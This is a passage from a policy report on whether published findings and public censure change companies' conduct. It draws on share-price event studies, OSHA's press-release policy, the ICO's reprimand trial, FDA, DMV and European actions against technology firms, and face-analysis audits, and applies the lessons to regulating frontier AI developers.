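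### Cyberattacks and AI failures

There are many more event studies of cyberattacks than of AI, and their results depend heavily on statistical choices. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* reports that companies lose $309 million in market value on the day the press reports an attack. The loss is larger when the news appears in influential outlets. It is also larger for a company's first attack, which fits the idea that investors react to what they did not already know. If an authority censured the same developer repeatedly, each new notice might have less effect.

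*Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) casts doubt on the average effect. The fall in share prices after cyber incidents was significant at the 1 percent level with ordinary standard errors, but it was no longer significant overall once those errors were corrected. Clear losses remained only in particular cases, mainly data breaches and attacks on health-sector companies.

The largest of these event studies on AI, *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. However, the events were failures rather than official findings, and the companies included businesses that used AI as well as any that built it.

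*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), a much smaller study, reports an average short-term share-price loss of 21 percent after AI incidents at five US financial companies. That is eight times the fall that British companies suffered for harming their own customers and investors. An average from so few companies can mislead badly, because one collapsing share price can dominate it. The companies with incidents also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than others, so some may have been in trouble for other reasons.

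The effect of AI news on one company's shares is also hard to isolate because the news affects rivals. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of the chip makers Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel raises AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD rises too, and Intel's fall looks larger against that index than it was. Bad news can also lower rivals' shares if investors fear that they have the same problem. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so a finding against one could easily distort any index of its peers.

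### From a fall in price to a change in conduct

Even a well-measured fall in share price is evidence only of what investors expect. The company may fix the problem, hire a better public relations team, or do nothing and wait for the price to recover. Armour and colleagues measured three days of trading and did not test whether the companies behaved better afterwards.

Motoki and Pinto studied companies' conduct as well as their share prices. US companies exposed to the GDPR lost between 0.6 and 1.1 percent of their value in the week the law became enforceable. They later invested more in data protection than other companies and became less likely to report a breach, with about ten fewer breaches a year overall. But the price fall and the better security both followed from a new law with large penalties, so the study is not evidence that the fall itself persuaded companies to improve security.

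A parent company's size can also hide the effect of a finding on its share price. Suppose an AI unit belongs to a group worth $3 trillion, and a published finding will cost the unit $5 billion. The group's shares should fall by about 0.17 percent. If they normally move by 1.5 percent a day, or $45 billion, no event study of a single case could detect the effect. If Google's share price stayed flat after a finding against its AI unit, an outsider could therefore conclude almost nothing about whether the finding hurt the unit.

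Investors can also affect a developer through the cost of its capital, and they seem to pay attention to AI policy. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk by kind of risk and tests whether shares that move with each kind of news earn unusual returns. For one kind, closely related to AI governance and regulation, the most exposed shares earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least exposed, after adjustment for standard market factors. Companies pay more for capital when investors require higher returns. However, the result concerns AI policy in general, and the study did not find the same pattern for every kind of AI risk.

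### What AI developers tell investors

Few frontier developers have a share price of their own. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are both listed, but they earn most of their money from advertising. Anthropic published its application to list in October 2026. Once its shares trade, investors' reactions to news about a frontier developer will be much easier to see.

Listed companies in the US must also describe their main risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports. The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024. These companies wrote mostly about legal and competitive risks.

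These warnings track risks to the companies more closely than risks to the public. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched recorded AI incidents to the filings of the companies that supplied or used the systems. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the company disclosed that type of risk in neither filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as security flaws and false answers, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

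In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet warned of that type of risk in its filings before and after the incident. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet mentioned no such risk in either filing.

The law partly explains the gap, because companies have to disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and harm to the public may never cost the company anything. Company size may explain some of the omissions instead, since one incident rarely matters to investors in a company as large as Amazon, but it can't explain the whole gap, because Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft each disclosed most of their system failures in advance and almost none of their social harms. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that authorities would have to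 hold companies to account for social harms, for instance by fining them, before investors heard much about those harms.

Disclosure has improved in one respect, as the share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies had never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents, and they usually left their existing warnings unchanged or revised them only in general terms. The figures leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

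Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the one Meta published before it listed. The filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. It also treats the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the company's relations with the Pentagon as risks to investors. Anthropic therefore considers at least some of the losses described in the previous section, those that come through reputation and government, serious enough to include in a legal document.

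The filing's length does not show that it is candid. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

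Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiang and others, which found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. If the same is true of official findings, a developer that has warned investors about nearly everything may lose less market value when an authority confirms one of the warnings.

Unhappy shareholders would also have little power over Anthropic's managers. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that a special class of share leaves the founders largely in control indefinitely. The company also has $131 billion on hand, so it does not need to raise money soon. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and Mowshowitz expects it to need still more. If it has to return to investors for that money, a damaged reputation could make raising it more expensive.

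## Natural experiments on publicity and compliance

An authority that publicises a breach wants to know whether companies then break fewer rules. Share prices don't measure this, because they reflect what investors expect. Comparing publicised companies with the rest is misleading, because authorities usually publicise the worst offenders. Some researchers have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident of timing exposes some companies to publicity but not other, very similar ones.

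### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The most convincing of these studies concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1 percent of workplaces a year, so the agency has to influence many employers it never visits. In May 2009, OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About 1 percent of inspections ended in penalties that large. The releases described the violations in detail, and the offices sent them to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who led the agency for most of the following eight years, called this "regulation by shaming".

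Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity. An employer with a $41,000 penalty has probably behaved much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. Because the two penalties are almost equal, a difference in what happens afterwards should come from the press release, not the fine. The British share-price study could not separate the two effects.

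Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, where managers and workers were most likely to see the coverage. He counted the violations that inspectors found there over the next three years. His method, a regression discontinuity, fits the equation

*V* = α + γ*D* + *f*(*P* − *c*) + error

where *V* is the number of violations at a nearby workplace, *P* is the penalty at the first workplace, and *c* is the cutoff. *D* is 1 if the penalty reached the cutoff and 0 if it did not. The function *f* allows for a gradual relationship between the size of the penalty and later violations, so γ measures only the sudden jump at the cutoff.

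Violations fell by 0.40 per inspection at the cutoff. But regional offices followed the rule loosely. Some publicised smaller cases, and some missed larger ones because the inspector sent the details too late. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points, so an actual release reduced violations by about 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or 1.7 per inspection. Johnson shows in the appendix that the effect shrinks with distance.

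| Same-sector workplaces within | Average violations without a release | Reduction after a release | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 2.3 | 1.68 | 73 |
| 10 km | 2.3 | 0.84 | 37 |
| 25 km | 2.2 | 0.81 | 37 |
| 50 km | 2.2 | 0.66 | 30 |

The improvement had not faded by the third year. The most dangerous kinds of violation also became rarer, and so did serious accidents at nearby workplaces.

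Employers could not easily have kept their penalties just under the cutoff, because OSHA never announced it. Johnson also found no suspicious cluster of penalties on either side of the cutoff, and workplaces just above and just below it had similar histories.

The 73 percent figure is imprecise, however. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. Also, OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, and accidents and complaints trigger many inspections. If publicity changes which workplaces have accidents, it also changes which ones inspectors visit. Inspections that OSHA planned in advance avoid this problem. Among those, the estimated fall in penalties at nearby workplaces was about as large as in the full sample, but only borderline significant.

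### Where the figure of 210 inspections comes from

Johnson's best-known claim is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. He explained the calculation in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in the same sector within 50 kilometres, and violations there are about 30 percent lower. An earlier study had found that an inspection reduces violations at the same workplace by 48 percent the next time inspectors come. These rounded figures give

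311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194

which is close to the published number. In a 2017 draft, Johnson had put it at "at least 40".

The comparison favours press releases because it counts a release's effect on neighbouring workplaces but an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. Inspections can deter neighbours too. Johnson cites research on pollution in which inspections that led to a fine reduced violations across the whole state. OSHA could issue a release only after an inspection had found serious violations, so the 210 figure supports publicising inspections rather than replacing them.

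Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted that press releases could have such a wide or lasting effect, because too many other things influence safety. The cutoff design addresses much of the doubt about breadth, and the three years of data address some of the doubt about duration. Foulke's better objection was that an employer with a hundred small violations might escape publicity while one with a single grave violation did not.

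The evidence that the releases deterred violations at the workplaces they named (specific deterrence) is weaker than the evidence that they deterred violations at other workplaces (general deterrence). Employers just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than those just below, compared with an average of about 2.5. When Johnson excluded inspections that followed accidents, complaints or referrals, the difference fell to 0.6 and was not statistically significant.

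### Why nearby employers responded

Violations of the publicised rules and of all other rules each fell by 0.22 per inspection at workplaces near a case above the cutoff. If employers had only learned which rules OSHA was enforcing, they should have fixed the problems named in the press release and ignored others. Some of this learning probably did take place, because violations of the publicised rules were less common to begin with and so fell by a larger percentage.

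Johnson's preferred explanation is that employers feared how their workers would react. People who discover that their job is dangerous may quit, demand higher pay or press for repairs, and unions make those demands harder to refuse. In counties where unions were relatively common, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection within 10 kilometres, but it had no detectable effect where unions were rare. Johnson found the same split between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by barring contracts that make every worker pay union fees. Even non-union employers improved if they were in a strongly unionised area.

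This is good evidence that a release works only if its audience has some power over the employer. It does not fully separate employers' fear of workers from their fear of OSHA, because workers, perhaps with a union's help, can complain to the agency and trigger an inspection. The corresponding differences in accidents were not statistically significant.

Local news coverage also mattered. Small newspapers were more likely than large ones to cover OSHA's press releases. Between 5 and 50 kilometres from the publicised workplace, violations fell by 1.29 where the main newspaper served few postal areas, compared with 0.42 where it served many.

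The policy did not last. Barab (2017), a former deputy head of OSHA, counted only two enforcement press releases in the first four months of the Trump administration, although more than 200 cases had penalties above $40,000. OSHA could still issue fines, but publicity depended on officials choosing to issue press releases.

### Restaurant grades in California

Los Angeles County, where restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in 1998, was for years the standard example of successful disclosure. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and reported in 2003 that grading had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

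Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up with better data and methods. Before grading began, Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. When the outbreak ended, illness fell in Los Angeles and also in neighbouring counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. In an earlier summary, Ho and colleagues describe placebo tests that treated those counties as if they had introduced grades and detected the same "effect".

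In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their original comparison with the whole of California. But they acknowledge that the fall in Los Angeles is not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, which is the fairer comparison if the outbreak was regional.

The Los Angeles data no longer support the claim that grades prevented illness, but grading may still have helped. A few outbreaks caused most of the admissions, so the numbers varied sharply from year to year, and the improved methods could have missed even a substantial benefit.

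*Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study in San Francisco, measured customers' reactions more directly. The city's restaurant hygiene scores were already public, but people began to see them while choosing where to eat when the review site Yelp added them to its pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others. When Yelp added a prominent warning to the pages of the worst restaurants, intentions fell by a further 9 percent, and restaurants with a warning became less likely to receive another.

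### Reprimands in place of fines in the UK

OSHA's releases always came on top of a fine, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, tried something closer to censure alone. In June 2022 it began a two-year trial in which it would mostly reprimand public bodies that broke data protection law, publish the reprimands, and save fines for the worst cases. In the ICO's *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024), the commissioner, John Edwards, explained that fining a public service can punish the victims of a breach a second time by shrinking the service's budget.

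The ICO issued 60 reprimands to public bodies during the trial, up from 39 in the previous two years. According to the ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024), public bodies paid £1.2 million in fines when they might otherwise have paid £23.2 million. Those totals include a few cases that ended after the trial, among them a £750,000 fine for the Police Service of Northern Ireland. The Department for Education alone avoided a proposed fine of about £10 million.

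The trial had no control group, and it was reviewed by ICO staff who had not run it. The reviewers could not attribute any trend in complaints or data breaches to the trial. They relied instead on interviews, workshops and small surveys, mainly of data protection officers, the employees who oversee an organisation's compliance with privacy law. The main survey had 22 respondents from central government and the devolved administrations.

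Ten of the 22 said their organisation had introduced or improved procedures because of the trial. Many described reputational damage as an effective deterrent, and one thought a public statement of failure was "much more significant than a fine". After the ICO reprimanded the Department for Work and Pensions for failing to redact personal information, seven of ten departments in a network of senior officials reported changing their own processes.

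Reprimands seem to have had less effect on the organisations that received them. One told the reviewers that it had fixed almost everything in its reprimand before the reprimand arrived. But the Ministry of Defence said that a reprimand over its backlog of requests for personal data had helped it get the resources to clear the backlog.

Outside central government, the results were worse. Data protection officers in health, policing and local government reported that senior managers took data protection less seriously now that a fine looked unlikely, and that it had become harder to argue for money and staff. One officer kept quiet about the new policy because colleagues complied better when they thought the ICO might fine them. Some organisations had wrongly concluded that the ICO no longer fined public bodies at all.

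The contrast is informative because the ICO had reduced fines across the public sector but had concentrated its extra outreach on central government. Edwards spoke at meetings of departments' chief operating officers, and his staff repeatedly surveyed them about what they had changed. Other public bodies also faced lower fines but did not get this attention, and many did not know about the reprimands. Few people read the reprimands on the ICO's website, where each had between 345 and 2,790 views from April 2023 to August 2024.

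The comparison is imperfect, since ministries differ from hospitals and councils, and data protection officers have their own reasons to want more attention from managers. But it fits the inequality for warning letters. Cutting fines lowers *pL*, and publication makes up for this only if *R* rises enough. The ICO has still kept the policy, with clearer rules about when it will fine. Edwards maintains that published reprimands create "strong reputational incentives", as Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog to continue with its public sector approach to data protection* reports.

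### From workplaces to AI developers

The figure of 210 inspections would be much smaller in frontier AI, because it depends on having hundreds of similar workplaces nearby. If a finding against one developer reduced violations by the same 30 percent at five rivals, each of which would otherwise have one inspection, the same calculation would give 5 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or about three inspections. Three thorough inspections of frontier developers might still be very valuable, but publicity would no longer reach many firms at little expense.

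The 30 percent figure may also be too high for frontier AI developers. OSHA introduced its policy without announcing it, and many employers probably learned from a newspaper that serious violations could make the news. Frontier developers already get heavy press coverage and have lawyers who follow every enforcement case. They would hear about a finding against a rival but might not learn much from it. Because there are so few of these companies, an authority also has to care more about whether the censured developer itself improves, and Johnson's evidence is weakest on that question.

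OSHA also had the advantage of rules that inspectors could check on the spot, such as a requirement for guardrails on walkways. By contrast, a regulator must use judgement to decide whether a developer has adequately reduced the risk that its model will help someone build a weapon, and the developer may know more about the model than the regulator does. If the developer disputes the finding, outsiders may not know whom to believe. Johnson's results therefore apply best to duties with a clear test, such as publishing a safety framework, reporting an incident on time or running an evaluation that the developer had promised.

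It would also be much harder to tell whether censure had made AI safer. Researchers could not settle whether restaurant grades prevented illness, even though hospitals recorded every admission. An AI catastrophe may happen once or never, so counting disasters will be useless for judging a policy. A regulator would have to track developers' conduct, as Johnson did with violations. Even incident reports are ambiguous, since a rise could reflect more accidents or more honest reporting.

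Employers' fear of their workers might carry over better. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but the best are scarce and can move to a rival, which gives them bargaining power. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson pointed out that employees at companies such as Google already publicise bad practices on social media, which might partly replace unions and local newspapers. But OSHA's releases described dangers to the workers themselves. A researcher whose employer skips a safety test is usually in no more danger than anyone else, and would have to object mainly on behalf of other people.

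The British trial involved public bodies, which do not compete for profit and whose users often cannot go elsewhere. An AI developer could lose customers after a reprimand, but it also has more to gain than a public body from treating the absence of a fine as permission. An AI regulator could copy the ICO's follow-up more easily than OSHA's reach. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the regulator could send each finding to senior managers at every rival, ask what they had changed in response, and ask again six months later.

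## How technology companies have answered official warnings

The workplace and privacy studies cover large groups of employers and public bodies, but individual cases show more closely how a technology company decides whether to comply. In the four cases below, an authority told a company that it was breaking the law. The genetic-testing company 23andMe stopped selling its health reports within about two weeks. WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, publicly refused to withdraw a feature. Tesla changed its advertising and then sued, and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI carried on.

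These four cases cannot show how often official warnings succeed, because they were chosen for this report and are well known partly because of how they ended. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sent two of the warnings, issues hundreds of letters a year that get little attention. The cases are more useful for comparing what each company stood to lose.

### Two warnings from the FDA

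23andMe sold a kit that let people send in saliva and receive reports on their genetic risk of disease. The FDA considered the kit a medical device, which a company may not sell without the agency's permission. In its *Warning Letter* of 22 November 2013, the FDA cited the company's website, which offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions. The agency told 23andMe to immediately stop selling the test until it was cleared, as Comstock reported in *FDA tells 23andMe to stop, get clearance*.

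The FDA and 23andMe had already held more than 14 meetings. 23andMe had applied for clearance, but more than five years after it began selling the test, it had left some of the necessary studies unfinished and had not started others. The FDA also had serious powers it had not yet used, since distributing an unapproved device is a federal crime, according to Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013).

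Three days after the date of the letter, 23andMe (2013) publicly admitted that it had "not met the FDA's expectations regarding timeline and communication". In early December it stopped offering health reports to new customers, although it kept selling ancestry reports and raw genetic data. The FDA authorised the company's first health-related test in February 2015 and a set of reports on disease risk in April 2017. Compliance was expensive, but 23andMe has since advertised itself as the only company with multiple FDA clearances for genetic health reports.

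WHOOP's case began similarly. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates a user's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep, after a one-time calibration with an ordinary cuff. In its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July, the FDA reasoned that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device regardless of WHOOP's disclaimers. The agency also worried that a falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension and delay treatment.

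WHOOP argued that its blood pressure feature fell under a legal exemption for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. It had told the FDA before the warning letter that it would keep marketing the feature. In the letter, the agency gave WHOOP 15 business days to report what it had done in response, and named seizure, an injunction and civil penalties as possible next steps. A month later WHOOP said it would not disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

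WHOOP kept selling the feature, and the FDA softened its position in January 2026, when it updated its guidance on wellness products. SGB Media, a sporting-goods trade publisher, reports that blood pressure measurements used only for wellness no longer need to be regulated as medical devices. The FDA closed the case in June, 11 months after the warning. WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, then wrote that many experts had told him removing the feature was the only way forward.

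The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) describes a more mixed outcome than his account, which makes it sound like a complete victory for defiance. WHOOP had refused to withdraw the feature, but it changed the feature and its labelling in response to the warning. The agency based its decision on those changes as well as on the new guidance, and the decision covers only the modified version. The FDA did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether WHOOP made the feature safer or only reworded the label.

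WHOOP had reason to doubt that the FDA would go beyond a warning letter and seize its products. Weeks before the letter, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, whose department includes the FDA, told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearable health products, as *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) noted. The FDA sent the warning anyway, and there is no direct evidence that Kennedy's views led to the new guidance.

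The two companies' legal positions also differed. 23andMe had applied for clearance, which made it hard to argue that it needed none, while WHOOP had disputed the FDA's authority over the feature from the start. The unsettled limits of that authority may therefore explain the outcome as much as political support does.

### Tesla and the suspended penalty

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses car makers and dealers in the state. It filed a complaint against Tesla in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), and made further accusations in November 2023. The dispute was over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which Tesla used for systems that a driver must constantly supervise.

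After California's DMV accused Tesla in 2023 of using misleading names for "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", the company renamed the second "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept "Autopilot". The DMV's case may not have been the only reason, because California had also passed a law against misleading claims of this kind.

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. She found the name "Full Self-Driving" plainly false and "Autopilot" misleading because it was ambiguous, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. She proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, and saw no reason to believe Tesla would stop unless the state could suspend them. Tesla called the remedy "draconian".

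The DMV adopted her findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence.

Tesla had much more to lose from a suspension of its California sales than from changing its marketing, which was all it had to do to avoid one. Californians registered more than 135,000 new Teslas in the first nine months of 2025, or about 15,000 a month, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. Tesla would not have lost all those sales during a suspension, because some buyers would have waited.

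Tesla's first public response was dismissive, objecting that no customer had come forward and saying that sales would continue uninterrupted. Five weeks later, it dropped Autopilot in the US and Canada. On 17 February 2026, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had done enough to avoid suspension.

Tesla also had a commercial motive for dropping Autopilot. Reuters' *Tesla drops Autopilot in pivot to FSD subscription model in US, Canada* (2026) describes the move as an attempt to push customers towards the more advanced system, which costs $99 a month. Tesla removed automatic steering from standard equipment at the same time, so drivers now have to subscribe to get even basic lane-centring, according to EVXL's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over FSD Branding While Grok Expands to Europe* (2026). The DMV could demand changes only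 in California, yet Tesla dropped Autopilot throughout the US and Canada. The deadline may have sped up a decision Tesla already found attractive.

Tesla sued to overturn the finding on 13 February, after it had already changed its marketing. It argued that the DMV had wrongly branded it a "false advertiser" and had never proved that the names confused consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Electrek counters that about a third of buyers in a survey commissioned for Tesla's defence were at least partly confused. The DMV said it would defend the finding in court.

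Tesla's lawsuit is the best evidence in these four cases that a company can care about a published finding even after escaping the penalty. Reputation is only part of the reason, because people injured in crashes can also use the finding against Tesla, and a federal judge had just upheld a $243 million verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash. A published finding can therefore make private lawsuits more expensive for a company even when the authority imposes no fine.

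The DMV's approach was close to the reintegrative shaming that Braithwaite recommends. It gave Tesla a way to correct the breach, publicly announced when Tesla had done so, and said it was pleased. Tesla still refused to accept the judgement. It wanted the court to erase the original finding, which remains even after a regulator announces that a company has corrected the breach.

### Clearview and the fines it did not pay

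Clearview AI, a US company, copies photographs of faces from the internet without permission and sells access to clients including police forces. In 2024 the company claimed on its website to have more than 50 billion photographs. Privacy groups complained to five European data protection authorities in 2021, and all five found its practices unlawful. Each fined the company, ordered it to delete data and stop processing it, or did both, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*.

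The French authority fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and gave it two months to comply. Clearview provided no evidence that it had done so, and the authority added a €5.2 million penalty in May 2023, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI*. Italy also fined the company €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete Italians' data. Three years later, Clearview had neither paid nor deleted the data, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. An Italian commissioner was seeking the FTC's help to officially notify the company.

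After the Dutch data regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in September 2024, the company's chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable", as Biometric Update reported in *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. Whether or not the fine was lawful, it would be hard to enforce. The investigative outlet Solomon (2025) found that Clearview appeared to have no offices, assets or legal representatives in the EU, and European authorities cannot seize assets in the US. If Clearview thought it had a 5 percent chance of ever having to pay the fine, its expected cost would be only about €1.5 million.

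Because the fines were so hard to collect, the European decisions against Clearview served largely as censure, and they did not persuade the company to comply. Most of the people in its photographs are not its customers, and an American police force that finds the tool useful loses little when a French regulator condemns the company.

Clearview conceded more when it faced an American court. In May 2022 it settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought in Illinois, and accepted a nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its database. This suggests that its defiance in Europe was due more to weak enforcement than to a general refusal to compromise.

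European authorities and campaigners have since looked for people and companies they can penalize more easily than Clearview itself. The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned companies working with it of "hefty fines", according to Fortune (2024). It also raised the possibility of holding Clearview's leaders personally liable. The trade site PPC Land reports that in October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, after the company ignored about €100 million in European fines. A prosecution could make it risky for those managers to travel to Europe, even if Clearview keeps no assets there.

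### What separated compliance from defiance

| | 23andMe | WHOOP | Tesla | Clearview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop selling the test until cleared | Correct the breach and report the steps taken | Fix the use of "Autopilot" within 60 days | Delete data and stop processing it |
| Next step | Seizure, court action or prosecution | Seizure, injunction or civil penalties | 30-day suspension of dealer licence | More fines, hard to collect |
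| Control over sales | Strong | Strong | Strong in California | Weak |
| Political support | None apparent | Health secretary promoted wearables | None apparent in California | None apparent in Europe |
| Response | Stopped health reports in about two weeks | Kept the feature but modified it within 11 months | Dropped "Autopilot" in five weeks, then sued | Did not comply with the French and Italian orders |

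The FDA had much the same powers over 23andMe and WHOOP, so legal powers alone do not explain the pattern. The companies also had to judge whether the agency would use those powers. In the inequality for warning letters, *L* was large in both cases, but WHOOP had more reason to think *p* was small. Tesla had much less room for doubt, because the DMV had already decided on the suspension and set a date for it to take effect unless Tesla acted.

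However, Tesla's five weeks make the process look faster than it is. More than three years passed between the first complaint and the decision, and Tesla used the name "Autopilot" throughout. The FDA got a quicker result from 23andMe by sending a letter without first holding a hearing. When an authority must prove its case before it can threaten a penalty, the company gets a fairer process but also more time to profit from the breach.

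Clearview did not comply with the European authorities' demands, which were specific and came with deadlines. The main reason seems to be that the authorities had little control over its sales. The FDA could threaten 23andMe's whole American business, and the DMV could close Tesla's showrooms in its largest US market, but Clearview could keep operating from the US.

A specific demand makes compliance easier to check. Anyone could see whether Tesla still advertised "Autopilot", while the public cannot tell what WHOOP changed. But a company can meet a narrow demand without addressing the larger danger. Tesla's name changes did not improve how its software drives. The federal road safety agency had opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas in October 2025, after linking the "Full Self-Driving" system to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes.

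These responses are hard to compare because complying demanded more of some companies than of others. Tesla had to give up a name, while 23andMe had to stop selling a central part of its product and WHOOP faced pressure to disable a feature it was promoting. Clearview would have had to delete part of the database on which its business depends. Tesla's compliance is therefore weaker evidence than 23andMe's of what a warning can achieve.

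WHOOP's case may also affect companies that never received a letter. Other makers of wearables saw a competitor keep its feature on sale for 11 months while the FDA revised its guidance. They may conclude that an early warning is open to negotiation, which would weaken general deterrence even if WHOOP made real improvements.

Most frontier developers want to sell in Europe, where the AI Office has power over their access to the market, so their position is closer to 23andMe's than to Clearview's. A developer without European offices or customers would be harder to reach, especially if it lets people download its models, because a later order could not retrieve the copies. California's SB 53 creates no licence to suspend, so a public letter there would lack the threat that the judge in Tesla's case thought necessary.

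## Public scorecards and outside reviews of AI developers

Researchers and campaign groups also publish findings about named AI developers, usually by scoring several on the same criteria. These reviewers cannot fine a company or take its product off the market. In the inequality for warning letters, *pL* is therefore close to zero, and the pressure has to come from *R*, the loss from bad publicity. Many of these groups repeat their scoring, so outsiders can see what changed after a bad result.

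### A retest of face-analysis software

The best-designed study of this kind is Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on the faces of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products misjudged fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men but more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

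All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on those versions in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates in percent.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
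| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

The ideal calculation would be

effect of naming = change at named companies − change at unnamed companies

Error rates on darker-skinned women fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points at the named companies. The change at the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, is unknown because nobody tested them the first time. Their error rates may have stayed the same or fallen from an even higher level. If they had also fallen by 10 points as the technology improved, naming would explain 12.5 points of the drop at the named companies.

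The largest gains came on the group that the audit had highlighted, which suggests, though only weakly, that the companies were responding to it, because errors on lighter-skinned men were already too low to fall much further. The speed of the new releases is stronger evidence. But Buolamwini and Gebru had sent the companies their results before publishing them, so the private warning alone might have prompted some of the improvement. The companies also knew which photographs the auditors used and could have tuned their software to them.

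Amazon's result is discouraging for general deterrence. In Johnson's study of workplace safety, employers improved after reading about a nearby employer's violations. Amazon's software still misclassified nearly a third of the darker-skinned women it was tested on, months after its rivals' failures with the same group were published.

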